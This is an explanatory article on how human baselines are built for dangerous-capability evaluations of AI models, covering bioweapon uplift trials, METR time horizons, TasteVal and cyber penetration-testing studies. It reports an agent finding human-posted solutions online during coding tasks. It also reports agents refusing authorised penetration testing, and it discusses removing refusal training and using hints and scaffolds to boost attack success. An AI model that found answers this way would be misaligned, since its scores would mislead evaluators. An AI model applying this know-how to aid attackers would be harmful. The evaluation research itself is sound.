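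Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that skill with AI doesn't matter, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, and the number of questions is a poor measure of their quality. The researchers suggest that using AI effectively may take more expertise than a four-hour course provides, and that future studies could train people more often.

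Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading a description does.

Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The paper reports the same problem in the DNA assembly task. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

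### The reanalysis of November 2026

Assisted novices who fail in a laboratory may know what to do but lack the hands-on skill to do it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and the think tank RAND, checked this explanation against participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

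The original analysis counted people as choosing correctly if their requests included the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead judged each person's choice by the pieces they used in their last attempt.

| People with AI | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 | 60 of 77 |
| Reached the hands-on step with a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
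| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 60 people, 48 requested materials and failed. In the original count, 44 of them appeared to have failed at the hands-on step. But in the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 had a plan that could not have worked, because 27 used the wrong pieces and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 17 had a workable plan but could not carry it out.

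The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. This matters for forecasting because a better model can correct wrong advice much more easily than it can make up for a beginner's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. The forecasters who predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 did not have this analysis.

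Hands-on skill still explains some of the failures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate in this group is also probably too high for novices in general, because people who found a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest. Rating people by their last attempt inflates the rate further, because someone who began with a good plan, failed at the hands-on work and then switched to a bad plan would count as a planning failure.

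As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 16% who actually did and the 18% of people without AI who succeeded. Better advice alone might have turned the AI group's slight disadvantage into a clear gain on this task, though not necessarily on the whole sequence.

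The counts don't show whether the model or the participant was responsible for the bad plans, since a model can answer a good question wrongly or give a reasonable answer to a question that omits important facts. The counts also cover only participants who had access to AI, so on their own they can't show whether its advice left participants worse off than searching the internet would have.

A future trial could test whether planning or hands-on skill holds novices back by adding a third group that receives a correct written plan and no AI. The main obstacle would be hands-on skill if that group also mostly failed, or knowing what to do if it did far better than the others. Such a trial would need harmless stand-in tasks, as Active Site's did.

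The reanalysis supports Jia and colleagues' argument that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. It isn't independent confirmation, because both pieces come from SecureBio and share an author, Nelly Mak.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues published their study in February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper, and found a much larger effect. Their novices completed eight sets of biology tasks, all on computers. The ten without technical backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The 47 with technical backgrounds took on coding tasks and a long virology project, and most did only one task, either with or without AI.

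People with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. They had up to an hour and a half for each question on four of the tests, four to six hours for each task on three others, and 13 hours for the virology project. Every half hour they gave their best answer so far and said how confident they were. On most tests, people with AI improved over time, while people without it hardly improved.

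Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the success rates whenever AI helps.

The ratio is so large partly because novices without AI scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, close to the score expected from random guessing. Test-takers must judge all five statements correctly to get a question right, so guessing would get only about 3% of the questions right. Internet access did little to help the novices with questions written for specialists.

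| Test | Novices with AI | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, best model alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Best model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone 21.1% |
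| Long virology project | 53.4% | Novices without AI 58.2% |

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could search the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices had up to 90 minutes on the tests in the first three rows, so their lead is partly due to the extra time.

The virology project was the only one of the eight where AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper that the project was based on. They suspect that participants then only had to read the right source, whereas AI might have helped a lot with finding it. Uplift can disappear if researchers give the control group what AI would have supplied.

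On most tests, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, it scored almost twice as high. The novices would have done better by copying its answers, so they must have been asking for the wrong things, choosing the wrong model or rejecting good answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, seems to be an exception, because novices with AI beat the best model on it. But the study used only 18 of its questions, so a score of 27.8% would mean five right answers. The researchers also stopped using the test early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

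Of the participants with AI, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave conflicting answers. They were overconfident, scoring about 45% on average when they said they were 100% confident. Participants without AI were even more overconfident, averaging about 35% at the same level of confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is only a rough guide, because AI annotators derived it from participants' written comments, and participants may not have mentioned refusals they met. The same annotators recorded AI refusals for 22% of the participants working without AI, so either the annotators misread some comments or some of those participants used AI against the rules.

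### How both studies can be right

The two studies' results are closer than the headlines suggest. Once converted from odds, the Scale AI and SecureBio study's interval is about 2.4 to 5.3 times the success rate without AI, which just overlaps with Active Site's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62. But the studies measured different things, so there is no reason to expect one number to fit both.

On a written test, a novice can get full marks by copying a model's correct answers without understanding them. In a laboratory, the same novice still has to use those answers to produce a living culture or a finished sample, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin the result.

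The choice of outcome widens the gap between the results of written tests and laboratory trials. Suppose a project has a planning stage and a hands-on stage, and AI raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 40% to 80%. If only one in ten of them can carry out the plan, with or without AI, the share who finish rises from 4% to 8%. A written test of planning would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but a laboratory trial the size of Active Site's would show about six successes with AI and three without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When Active Site counted progress through the smaller steps instead of completed projects, its results leaned towards the group with AI.

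A wrong answer also does more harm in a laboratory than on a written test, where it affects only one question. Someone who assembles the wrong pieces of DNA may not find out for days, and even then may not learn whether the plan or the handling was at fault. The novices in both studies had trouble telling good advice from bad, but in the laboratory this could hold up every later step.

Active Site saw the clearest gain from AI in growing cells, which is hands-on work that people usually learn from a teacher. Choosing pieces of DNA is desk work, yet more than half of the people who attempted it with AI ended up with a plan that could not work. How much AI helped seems to have depended more on whether its advice was right, and on whether a beginner could tell, than on whether the work took place at a desk or a laboratory bench. If so, the Active Site result will go out of date fastest for the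 tasks where the models were wrong in 2025, because a novice's inability to check advice matters much less when the advice is correct.

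## Tools, time, training and pay for the human participants

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study outscored experts partly because the novices had more time for each question. Any human baseline reflects working conditions as well as skill. McCaslin and colleagues compare this problem to elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. If evaluators draw out people's ability poorly, the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. A fuller report would add the incentives and the time people actually spent on a typical question.

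### What working conditions do to a score

Unfamiliar software mostly adds a fixed amount of time to a task, so it distorts the times for short tasks the most. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed recordings of 50 attempts by professionals at METR's tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A recorded time of 10 minutes may therefore include only two and a half minutes of the work being measured.

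The time limit can determine whether a study measures any uplift, even when the AI saves participants the same amount of time. Suppose every novice needs six hours to finish a task without AI and three hours with it. In a two-hour session nobody finishes, so the measured uplift is zero. In a four-hour session everyone with AI finishes and nobody else does, so the measured uplift is 100 percentage points. In an eight-hour session everyone finishes, so the measured uplift is zero again.

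People who have no time to look things up seem less capable than they would in a real project. Professionals forget details they haven't used for a year and normally look them up. In the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. Models seldom need to do this, so a tight time limit hurts people more.

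Pay affects how hard people try. Someone on a flat hourly rate earns as much for a careless answer as for a careful one, and earns more by working slowly. A flat fee per task rewards haste. A bonus for good results can fix these problems, but METR found that a badly designed one may give people a reason to stop trying. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a survey of pay in studies of people making decisions with AI, found that 41 of 88 papers mentioned only a base payment. Researchers usually set the rate by rule of thumb without explaining it.

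### METR's human baselines

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. "Length" here means the time a skilled person needs, so every horizon depends on a human baseline. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, Kwa and colleagues assume that

$$P(\text{model succeeds}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%. If METR recorded every human time at half its true value, every horizon would also come out at half its true value.

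The original set had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of day-long problems in AI research engineering. The other 66 took between one and 30 seconds, and METR's own staff timed those with a special web page because the usual software would have added more time than the tasks took.

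For the longer tasks, METR hired outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's recruitment notice, listed in Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Contractor Software Engineers*, did not require credentials. METR instead judged applicants on a paid sample task lasting up to eight hours, which directly tests the skill the evaluation needs.

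The contractors worked in the same software environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. The notice offers $100 an hour, plus a bonus for whoever completes a task fastest. The bonus is $100 for each hour the task takes people on average. If nobody succeeds, the contractors who tried the task share the bonus equally.

This scheme gives people a reason to abandon hard tasks. If a contractor has a 10% chance of winning an $800 bonus after eight hours of work, the bonus is worth $10 an hour on average. A one-hour task with a 50% chance of a $100 bonus is worth $50 an hour, so the contractor can expect to earn more by switching to it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payments encouraged contractors to guess quickly or quit early. They designed the scheme to collect successful attempts, not to measure how often people succeed.

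People succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for models. They would have expected around eight hours, because METR paid for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low, so the 110-minute horizon of OpenAI's o3 does not show that it had overtaken experienced professionals.

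A later analysis, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, compares the reliability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with that of METR's contractors and finds that the model has basically caught up. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks, the model would match people only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes. Nobody has measured the performance of well-motivated people, so the contractors' success rates can't show whether the model is at human level.

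### Measured and estimated times

Many of METR's longest tasks have no measured human time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest from such things as the time staff took when checking a task or the length of similar tasks.

Estimates of how long a task takes people can be wrong in either direction. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four issues from a well-known coding benchmark that annotators had rated as taking under 15 minutes to fix. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes an incentive to overestimate. Nobody had completed the contributor's task under METR's conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester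 the contributor had recruited. Both were paid more if that number was higher. The contributor says they reported honestly, but notes that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the long-run trend hardly changed. This may be because the models of early 2025 failed nearly all of those tasks, so errors in the estimated lengths made little difference. That explanation applies less to newer models. METR's January 2026 update puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval reaching past 12 hours, so the estimated tasks increasingly determine the result for the strongest models.

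Cost gives METR a good reason for the gap. One of its researchers told the contributor in reply that timing people had already cost more than $150,000.

### The bias from counting only successes

Where METR has measured times, it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product. It suits working times because a few very slow people can greatly inflate an ordinary average. The problem is that METR leaves out everyone who failed.

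Suppose five people would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to complete a task, and evaluators stop every attempt at 8 hours. Only the first three finish:

$$\text{successes only: } (2 \times 4 \times 8)^{1/3} = 4 \text{ hours}$$

$$\text{everyone: } (2 \times 4 \times 8 \times 16 \times 32)^{1/5} = 8 \text{ hours}$$

The evaluators record half the true time because they timed only the fastest people. The error grows with the length of the task. In each row of the next table, everyone takes twice as long as in the row above.

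| Hours the five people need | True geometric mean | Finish within 8 hours | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 8 hours | 3 of 5 | 4 hours |
| 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 16 hours | 2 of 5 | 5.7 hours |
| 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 32 hours | 1 of 5 | 8 hours |

The last task is four times as long as the first but appears only twice as long, and no task can appear longer than eight hours. A model that completes the last task half the time would get a horizon of 8 hours instead of 32. Kwa and colleagues write that on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, they may likewise be underestimating both the models' ability and how fast it is growing.

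Early quitting therefore distorts METR's two human measures in opposite directions. It lowers people's success rate, so a safety team that compares success rates will tend to overstate the danger from a model. It also removes slow attempts from the average time, which makes people look faster than they are, so a team that relies on time horizons will tend to understate the danger.

Evaluators can remove much of the bias by using the median of all attempts and counting unfinished ones as longer than the limit. In the first row of the table, the middle person of the five takes 8 hours, which matches the true geometric mean. The median doesn't depend on exactly how long the two slowest people would have taken. In the other two rows, the middle person doesn't finish, so the evaluators can report only "more than 8 hours", which is correct but imprecise.

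Counting people who failed among the slowest works if they would have needed longer than those who succeeded. But someone who quit after an hour to earn a bonus elsewhere might have finished in three, and counting that person among the slowest would overstate how long the task takes. Kwa and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for dropping failures, since many of their contractors seemed to have stopped because of boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Evaluators who want to use the failures therefore have to record why each attempt ended.

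Evaluators still commonly time tasks using only people's correct attempts. *Think Fast* (June 2026) estimated the length of task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Of its 733 new human attempts, it used only the 495 correct ones to time the tasks.

### Contractors and maintainers

A professional who is new to a project may be far slower than one who works on it every day. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors and to the maintainers, the staff who look after the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On three of the problems, the maintainers needed about 5 minutes, while the contractors took 69, 81 and 93. On a fourth, a maintainer took 20 minutes and a contractor took 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

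The contractors were skilled, but they didn't know this code or some of the tools it relied on. The AI models were familiar with the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project. One problem required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, while the three models Kwa and colleagues tested failed in all of about 30 attempts. The contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not.

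METR's horizons should therefore be read as the time a newcomer would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because both the people and the models have much less context than a professional in an ordinary job. Dividing o3's 110 minutes by 18 and by 5 gives roughly 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's work. This conversion rests on four problems from one repository. The gap between newcomers and maintainers is probably smaller on METR's standard tasks, which METR designed to need little background.

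Samuel Albanie, commenting on the paper, attributes the difference to onboarding. The maintainers had already spent a long time learning the code, its history and the team's plans, while the contractors had to learn all of this during the task. He expects AI agents to gain most of the same advantage once companies let them read the team's emails, chat threads and past discussions. If he is right, a model tested without those records could perform much better as soon as a company gives it access to them, without any change to the model.

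Evaluators should choose which professionals to hire based on the threat model. A skilled contractor who has never seen a company's systems is a fair stand-in for an outsider trying to break into them. If the worry is instead that AI will take over research at an AI developer, the model should be compared with the developer's own engineers, who know the code. Comparing it with contractors in that case would make it look much closer to replacing staff than it is.

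### RE-Bench and the time allowed

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, shows that the length of a session can determine whether people or AI models score higher. Its tasks include making a training script run faster and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. People had eight hours to get the best score they could.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, describes how people and models used that time differently. People achieved little in the first two hours, while they got oriented, and then kept improving hour after hour. The models made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops. A two-hour limit therefore favoured the models, while people did better with eight hours. Both limits are valid, but the longer one is the better guide for a threat model in which the work takes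 weeks.

Newer models soon became competitive with people working a full day. Kwa and colleagues counted how often models matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from late 2024, matched it in 11% of its runs, and o3 matched it in 40% a few months later. The people in RE-Bench could use AI tools, so their average score may be higher than unaided experts would have achieved.

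### TasteVal

By October 2026, the best model outperformed experts on a benchmark of research skill over a much longer stretch of work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how well people and models choose experiments and learn from the results. Instead of writing code, participants described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which implemented it and reported what happened. People and models used the same agent, so nobody lost points for programming slowly or using unfamiliar development software.

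The 24 experts had done research directly related to their problems and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting the problem, which they knew only in outline, each spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review. Part of the slow start seen in RE-Bench therefore happened before the clock began, but one expert could have four times as much preparation as another.

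People and models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and none ran out of time.

The experts still had to learn how to use the set-up. An automatic monitor rejected proposals that were too vague or broke the rules, an average of 5.6 per expert run compared with about 0.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing than in the first 10. Rejections did not use up the computing budget, so the experts probably lost little except working time, but a practice problem beforehand could have prevented many of the rejections.

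Jaffe and Sherburn score models by how efficiently they use computing. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the eight problems and refused the other. Its average run cost $282, including computing, about one thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's.

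By the end of the full budget, the model had improved on a simple starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert had, so the multiplier of 2.3 is not a ratio of their final results. The multiplier matters for forecasts of how fast AI research could go when computing is scarce, but the 1.14 figure is more relevant to whether the model finds solutions that experts would miss.

On these problems, the time limit no longer affects whether the model or the experts do better. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results for shorter budgets, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for budgets of at least 10 hours of computing, and they saw no clear sign that the experts would overtake it with more than 40 hours. But the problems give fast, reliable feedback, which most frontier research lacks. The multipliers of two earlier models fell by roughly half on versions of four problems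 that hid the scoring method, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

### How two or three attempts set the bar

For each TasteVal problem, the bar is the best attempt by any expert. There were 24 expert runs on eight problems, an average of three each, and some problems had only two. Problems with more experts have higher bars, because the best of two randomly chosen experts falls on average at the 67th percentile of the profession, the best of three at the 75th, and the best of ten at the 91st.

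With so few attempts, a baseline can also be low by chance. If three experts attempt a problem, there is a one in eight chance that all three are below the median of their profession. Across eight problems with three experts each, the best attempt would be worse than a typical expert's on about one problem. With two experts, the chance for each problem is one in four.

The published interval only partly reflects this. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the problems and the models' runs while keeping the experts' results fixed. An unlucky pair of experts on one problem adds to the variation between problems, so the interval includes some of that luck. It doesn't account for how much higher the bar would be on every problem if more experts had tried.

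A rough estimate of this effect requires an assumption about how much experts differ. Suppose that experts' efficiency in using computing follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of two of the median. The best of ten experts would then typically be 1.6 times as efficient as the best of three, and Opus 5.5's multiplier would fall from 2.3 to about 1.4. If two thirds of experts were instead within a factor of three, the multiplier would fall to about 1.1, and the model's lead would almost disappear.

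The bar is still demanding in one respect, because it compares the best human attempt with the average of a model's runs. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 uses computing more efficiently than a typical expert on problems like these, but much weaker evidence that it beats the best people in the field. The 24 expert runs cost about $219,000 in total, and testing the second claim with ten experts on each problem would cost about $730,000.

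### Conditions for a professional and for a novice

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of participant. An evaluator with a specific threat model should adjust it.

| Condition | Professional | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Their usual tools, and a practice task in the test environment | Supplied tools, and a practice task unrelated to the test |
| Preparation | A fixed number of paid reading hours, the same for every expert on a task | As much practice as the threat model assumes, the same in both groups |
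| Time limit | About four times as long as the task is likely to take | Several weeks for a practical project |
| Pay | Hourly wage, and a bonus for succeeding at one assigned task | Hourly wage, and a bonus for each stage completed |
| Records | Set-up time, working time and the reason for stopping | The same, and progress at regular intervals |

For professionals, assigning a single task for the day matters more than the size of the bonus. METR's contractors quit hard tasks because easier ones paid better. If leaving early means losing the rest of the day's wages, a contractor has a reason to continue. The bonus should depend on meeting a fixed standard. If it goes to the fastest participant, anyone who suspects that a colleague has already won has little reason to finish.

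A generous time limit is expensive. In the earlier example, the evaluator pays for 62 hours if all five people are allowed to finish, but 30 with an eight-hour limit. At $100 an hour, one task costs $6,200 instead of $3,000. An evaluator who can't afford this can keep the shorter limit and report the median of all attempts.

Novices need a different bonus because so few of them finish. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so a $1,000 bonus for completing them would have an expected value of about $66. Splitting the $1,000 into $200 for each of the trial's five tasks would raise the expected value to about $340 at that group's success rates, and would give people who had no hope of finishing something to work for. Novices might then spend all their time on the easy tasks, so the later tasks should pay more. The bonuses must be the same with and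 without AI, or the trial will measure the effect of money along with the effect of the model.

Recording progress at regular intervals lets evaluators calculate uplift for several time limits from one study, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with computing budgets. This is especially useful in studies of novices, because nobody knows in advance how many weeks they will need.

Practice before a trial also changes what kind of attacker the participants represent. Six weeks of laboratory training beforehand would have disqualified Active Site's novices from its trial. If the threat model assumes an attacker who starts with no experience and practises for six weeks, that practice should be part of the trial, so that the AI group can use the model while it learns.

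## Giving the model and the humans comparable conditions

A comparison between a model and people can be fair in two senses. The conditions can be equal, with both sides getting the same task, tools, time and number of attempts, or they can be realistic, with each side getting what it would have in the threat model, even if that is unequal.

Comparing the model and the professional at equal numbers of attempts can give the opposite answer from comparing them at equal cost. Suppose a professional succeeds in half of all attempts and charges $600 for each, while a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at $3 each. With one attempt per side, the professional is 25 times as likely to succeed. But $600 also buys 200 runs of the model, and if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. Unlike the professional, the model can also be copied, so an attacker with $3,000 could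 run a thousand copies at once and wait no longer than for a single run.

Equal conditions are suitable for testing whether a model is as skilled as a professional. Realistic conditions are usually a better guide to danger, and they don't always favour the model, because real targets have defenders and most test systems don't.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that can't sensibly take the same test. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), borrows their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, but perhaps only because its vocal tract can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught one sign language. It learned some words but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence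 of a missing ability than the failure to speak.

Firestone suggests giving machines the limits humans have, giving humans the limits machines have, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, some image-recognition systems confidently label patterned noise as a crossword puzzle, which is less bizarre given that they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to pick from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

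Firestone asked whether machines process information as people do, so differences in speed or memory were distractions to remove. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, those differences may be what makes the model dangerous, and slowing it to human speed takes away an advantage it would really have. A more useful test here is whether someone in the threat model could remove whatever limits the model's performance. An attacker may be able to give the model better tools, a larger budget or training that stops it refusing, so a low score caused by the lack of any of these doesn't show that the danger is absent. But an evaluation that leaves out the target's security staff may overstate the danger, because an attacker can't dismiss them.

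### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds in a share $p$ of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts therefore succeeds at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

A model that averages 20% will not necessarily do better with ten attempts than with one. It may have a one-in-five chance on every task, in which case more attempts help, or it may always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never the others, in which case they don't. Evaluators can tell the difference by running every task several times and reporting the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

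An attacker can use all ten attempts when each failure wastes little time or material and goes unnoticed, and when a success is easy to recognise. For example, someone looking for flaws in a program they have downloaded can run a model as often as they can afford, and nobody sees the failures. In a laboratory, each failure may use up weeks of work and scarce materials, and a novice may be unable to tell which of ten plans is sound.

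Against a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose they notice each failure with probability $d$, and the attacker then has to stop. The chance of success within $k$ attempts becomes

$$P = p \times \frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}, \quad \text{where } r = (1 - p)(1 - d)$$

An attacker with a 20% chance of success on each of ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders end the attack when they notice a failure, that chance falls to 78% if they notice one failure in twenty, and to 50% if they notice one in four. If they notice every failure, it is 20%, the same as for a single attempt. The number of attempts an evaluation should allow therefore depends on how well defended the target is.

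People improve when they repeat a task because they remember what failed, whereas each separate model run starts with no memory of earlier ones. At the least, evaluators should summarise both sides' results in the same way, for example by comparing the best of ten model runs with the best of ten professionals rather than with the professionals' average.

### Budget, tools and hints

In the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), models get at most 2.5 million tokens for each task in a set of self-contained hacking challenges. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. The Institute keeps the cap because it makes models from different years comparable, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap is sensible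 for measuring a trend, but failing a task under it is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, since an attacker may be willing to pay for more tokens.

The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a scaffold, can change the result as much as the budget does. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for security flaws in a live university network. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built for this kind of work. It outscored two in OpenAI's Codex and none in a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. An evaluator who had tried only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse than every professional.

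Shorter tests can miss this effect. On Cybench, a collection of challenges from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A missing tool can have a much larger effect. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes two agents that failed web challenges even with the strongest model, largely because they had little support for interactive web sessions, which any human competitor with a browser has.

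Hints are another condition that can differ between the model and the humans. When Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 more concrete hints in *AgentCyberRange*, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on tasks that involve breaking into websites, and from 31.7% to 46.3% on tasks that begin after a break-in. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed but professionals had found, and it then found each of them at least once. ARTEMIS seems to have more trouble noticing where to look than doing the work. The score with hints is therefore closer to what a skilled attacker could get from the model, and the score without them is closer to what a novice could get. If evaluators want equal conditions, they need to give the professionals the same hints.

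### Refusals

Two of the agents in the university study, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because they refused the task, so their results don't measure what their underlying models could do. ARTEMIS used the same models and met no refusals.

How evaluators score refusals can determine whether a model outperforms the human baseline. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. It scores 30% if evaluators count refusals as failures, 50% if they exclude them, and 70% if they count them as successes, as OpenAI did in its adjusted scores for GPT-Rosalind-6. If professionals average 45%, the model scores below them under the first rule and above them under the other two.

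Counting refusals as failures is realistic only for a user who gives up when the model refuses. Leaving them out assumes that the refused tasks are as easy as the rest, which is doubtful because models are most likely to refuse the tasks that look most harmful. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit on the model's score. It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which avoids this choice, and to report the public version's refusal rate separately as a measure of its safeguards.

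### Test answers seen in training

A model may have met a test's questions and answers in its training data. Suppose this is true of a fifth of the questions, and that the model gets 90% of those right and 30% of the others. Its overall score is

$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 42\%$$

If professionals average 35%, the model appears to beat them, although it does worse than they do on questions it has never seen.

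Keeping the questions unpublished is the best protection against memorised answers. If a test is already public, evaluators can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score drops. A drop may only mean that the new questions are harder, so the human participants should take both sets too. If their scores stay the same while the model's falls, the model has probably memorised answers to the public questions.

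A model can also find answers while it works. In METR's *Research Update*, a 2025 study of coding tasks from public software projects, an agent several times found the solution that a human developer had posted online. METR excluded those runs.

A score that reflects memory can still indicate danger, though. If the threat is an attacker who uses well-known flaws against systems that nobody has updated, remembering published solutions makes a model dangerous. If the threat requires solving a new problem, only the score on unseen questions is relevant.

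### What counts as success

In a 2025 study of scoring, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large software projects to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found that none could be merged into the project without changes. METR roughly estimated that even the four that had passed the tests would each need about 26 more minutes of work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

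The sample of four solutions is small. If half of all solutions that pass the tests were ready to merge, a sample this size would still contain none about one time in sixteen. The model is also long out of date, and both projects have unusually high standards.

Whether such faults should count depends on the threat model. Undocumented code is an obstacle to automating research at an AI developer, where other people and models have to build on it for months. A criminal only needs a program that works once, so passing the automatic tests is closer to the right measure for that threat. Even so, one of the four solutions that passed also had a fault in its core function.

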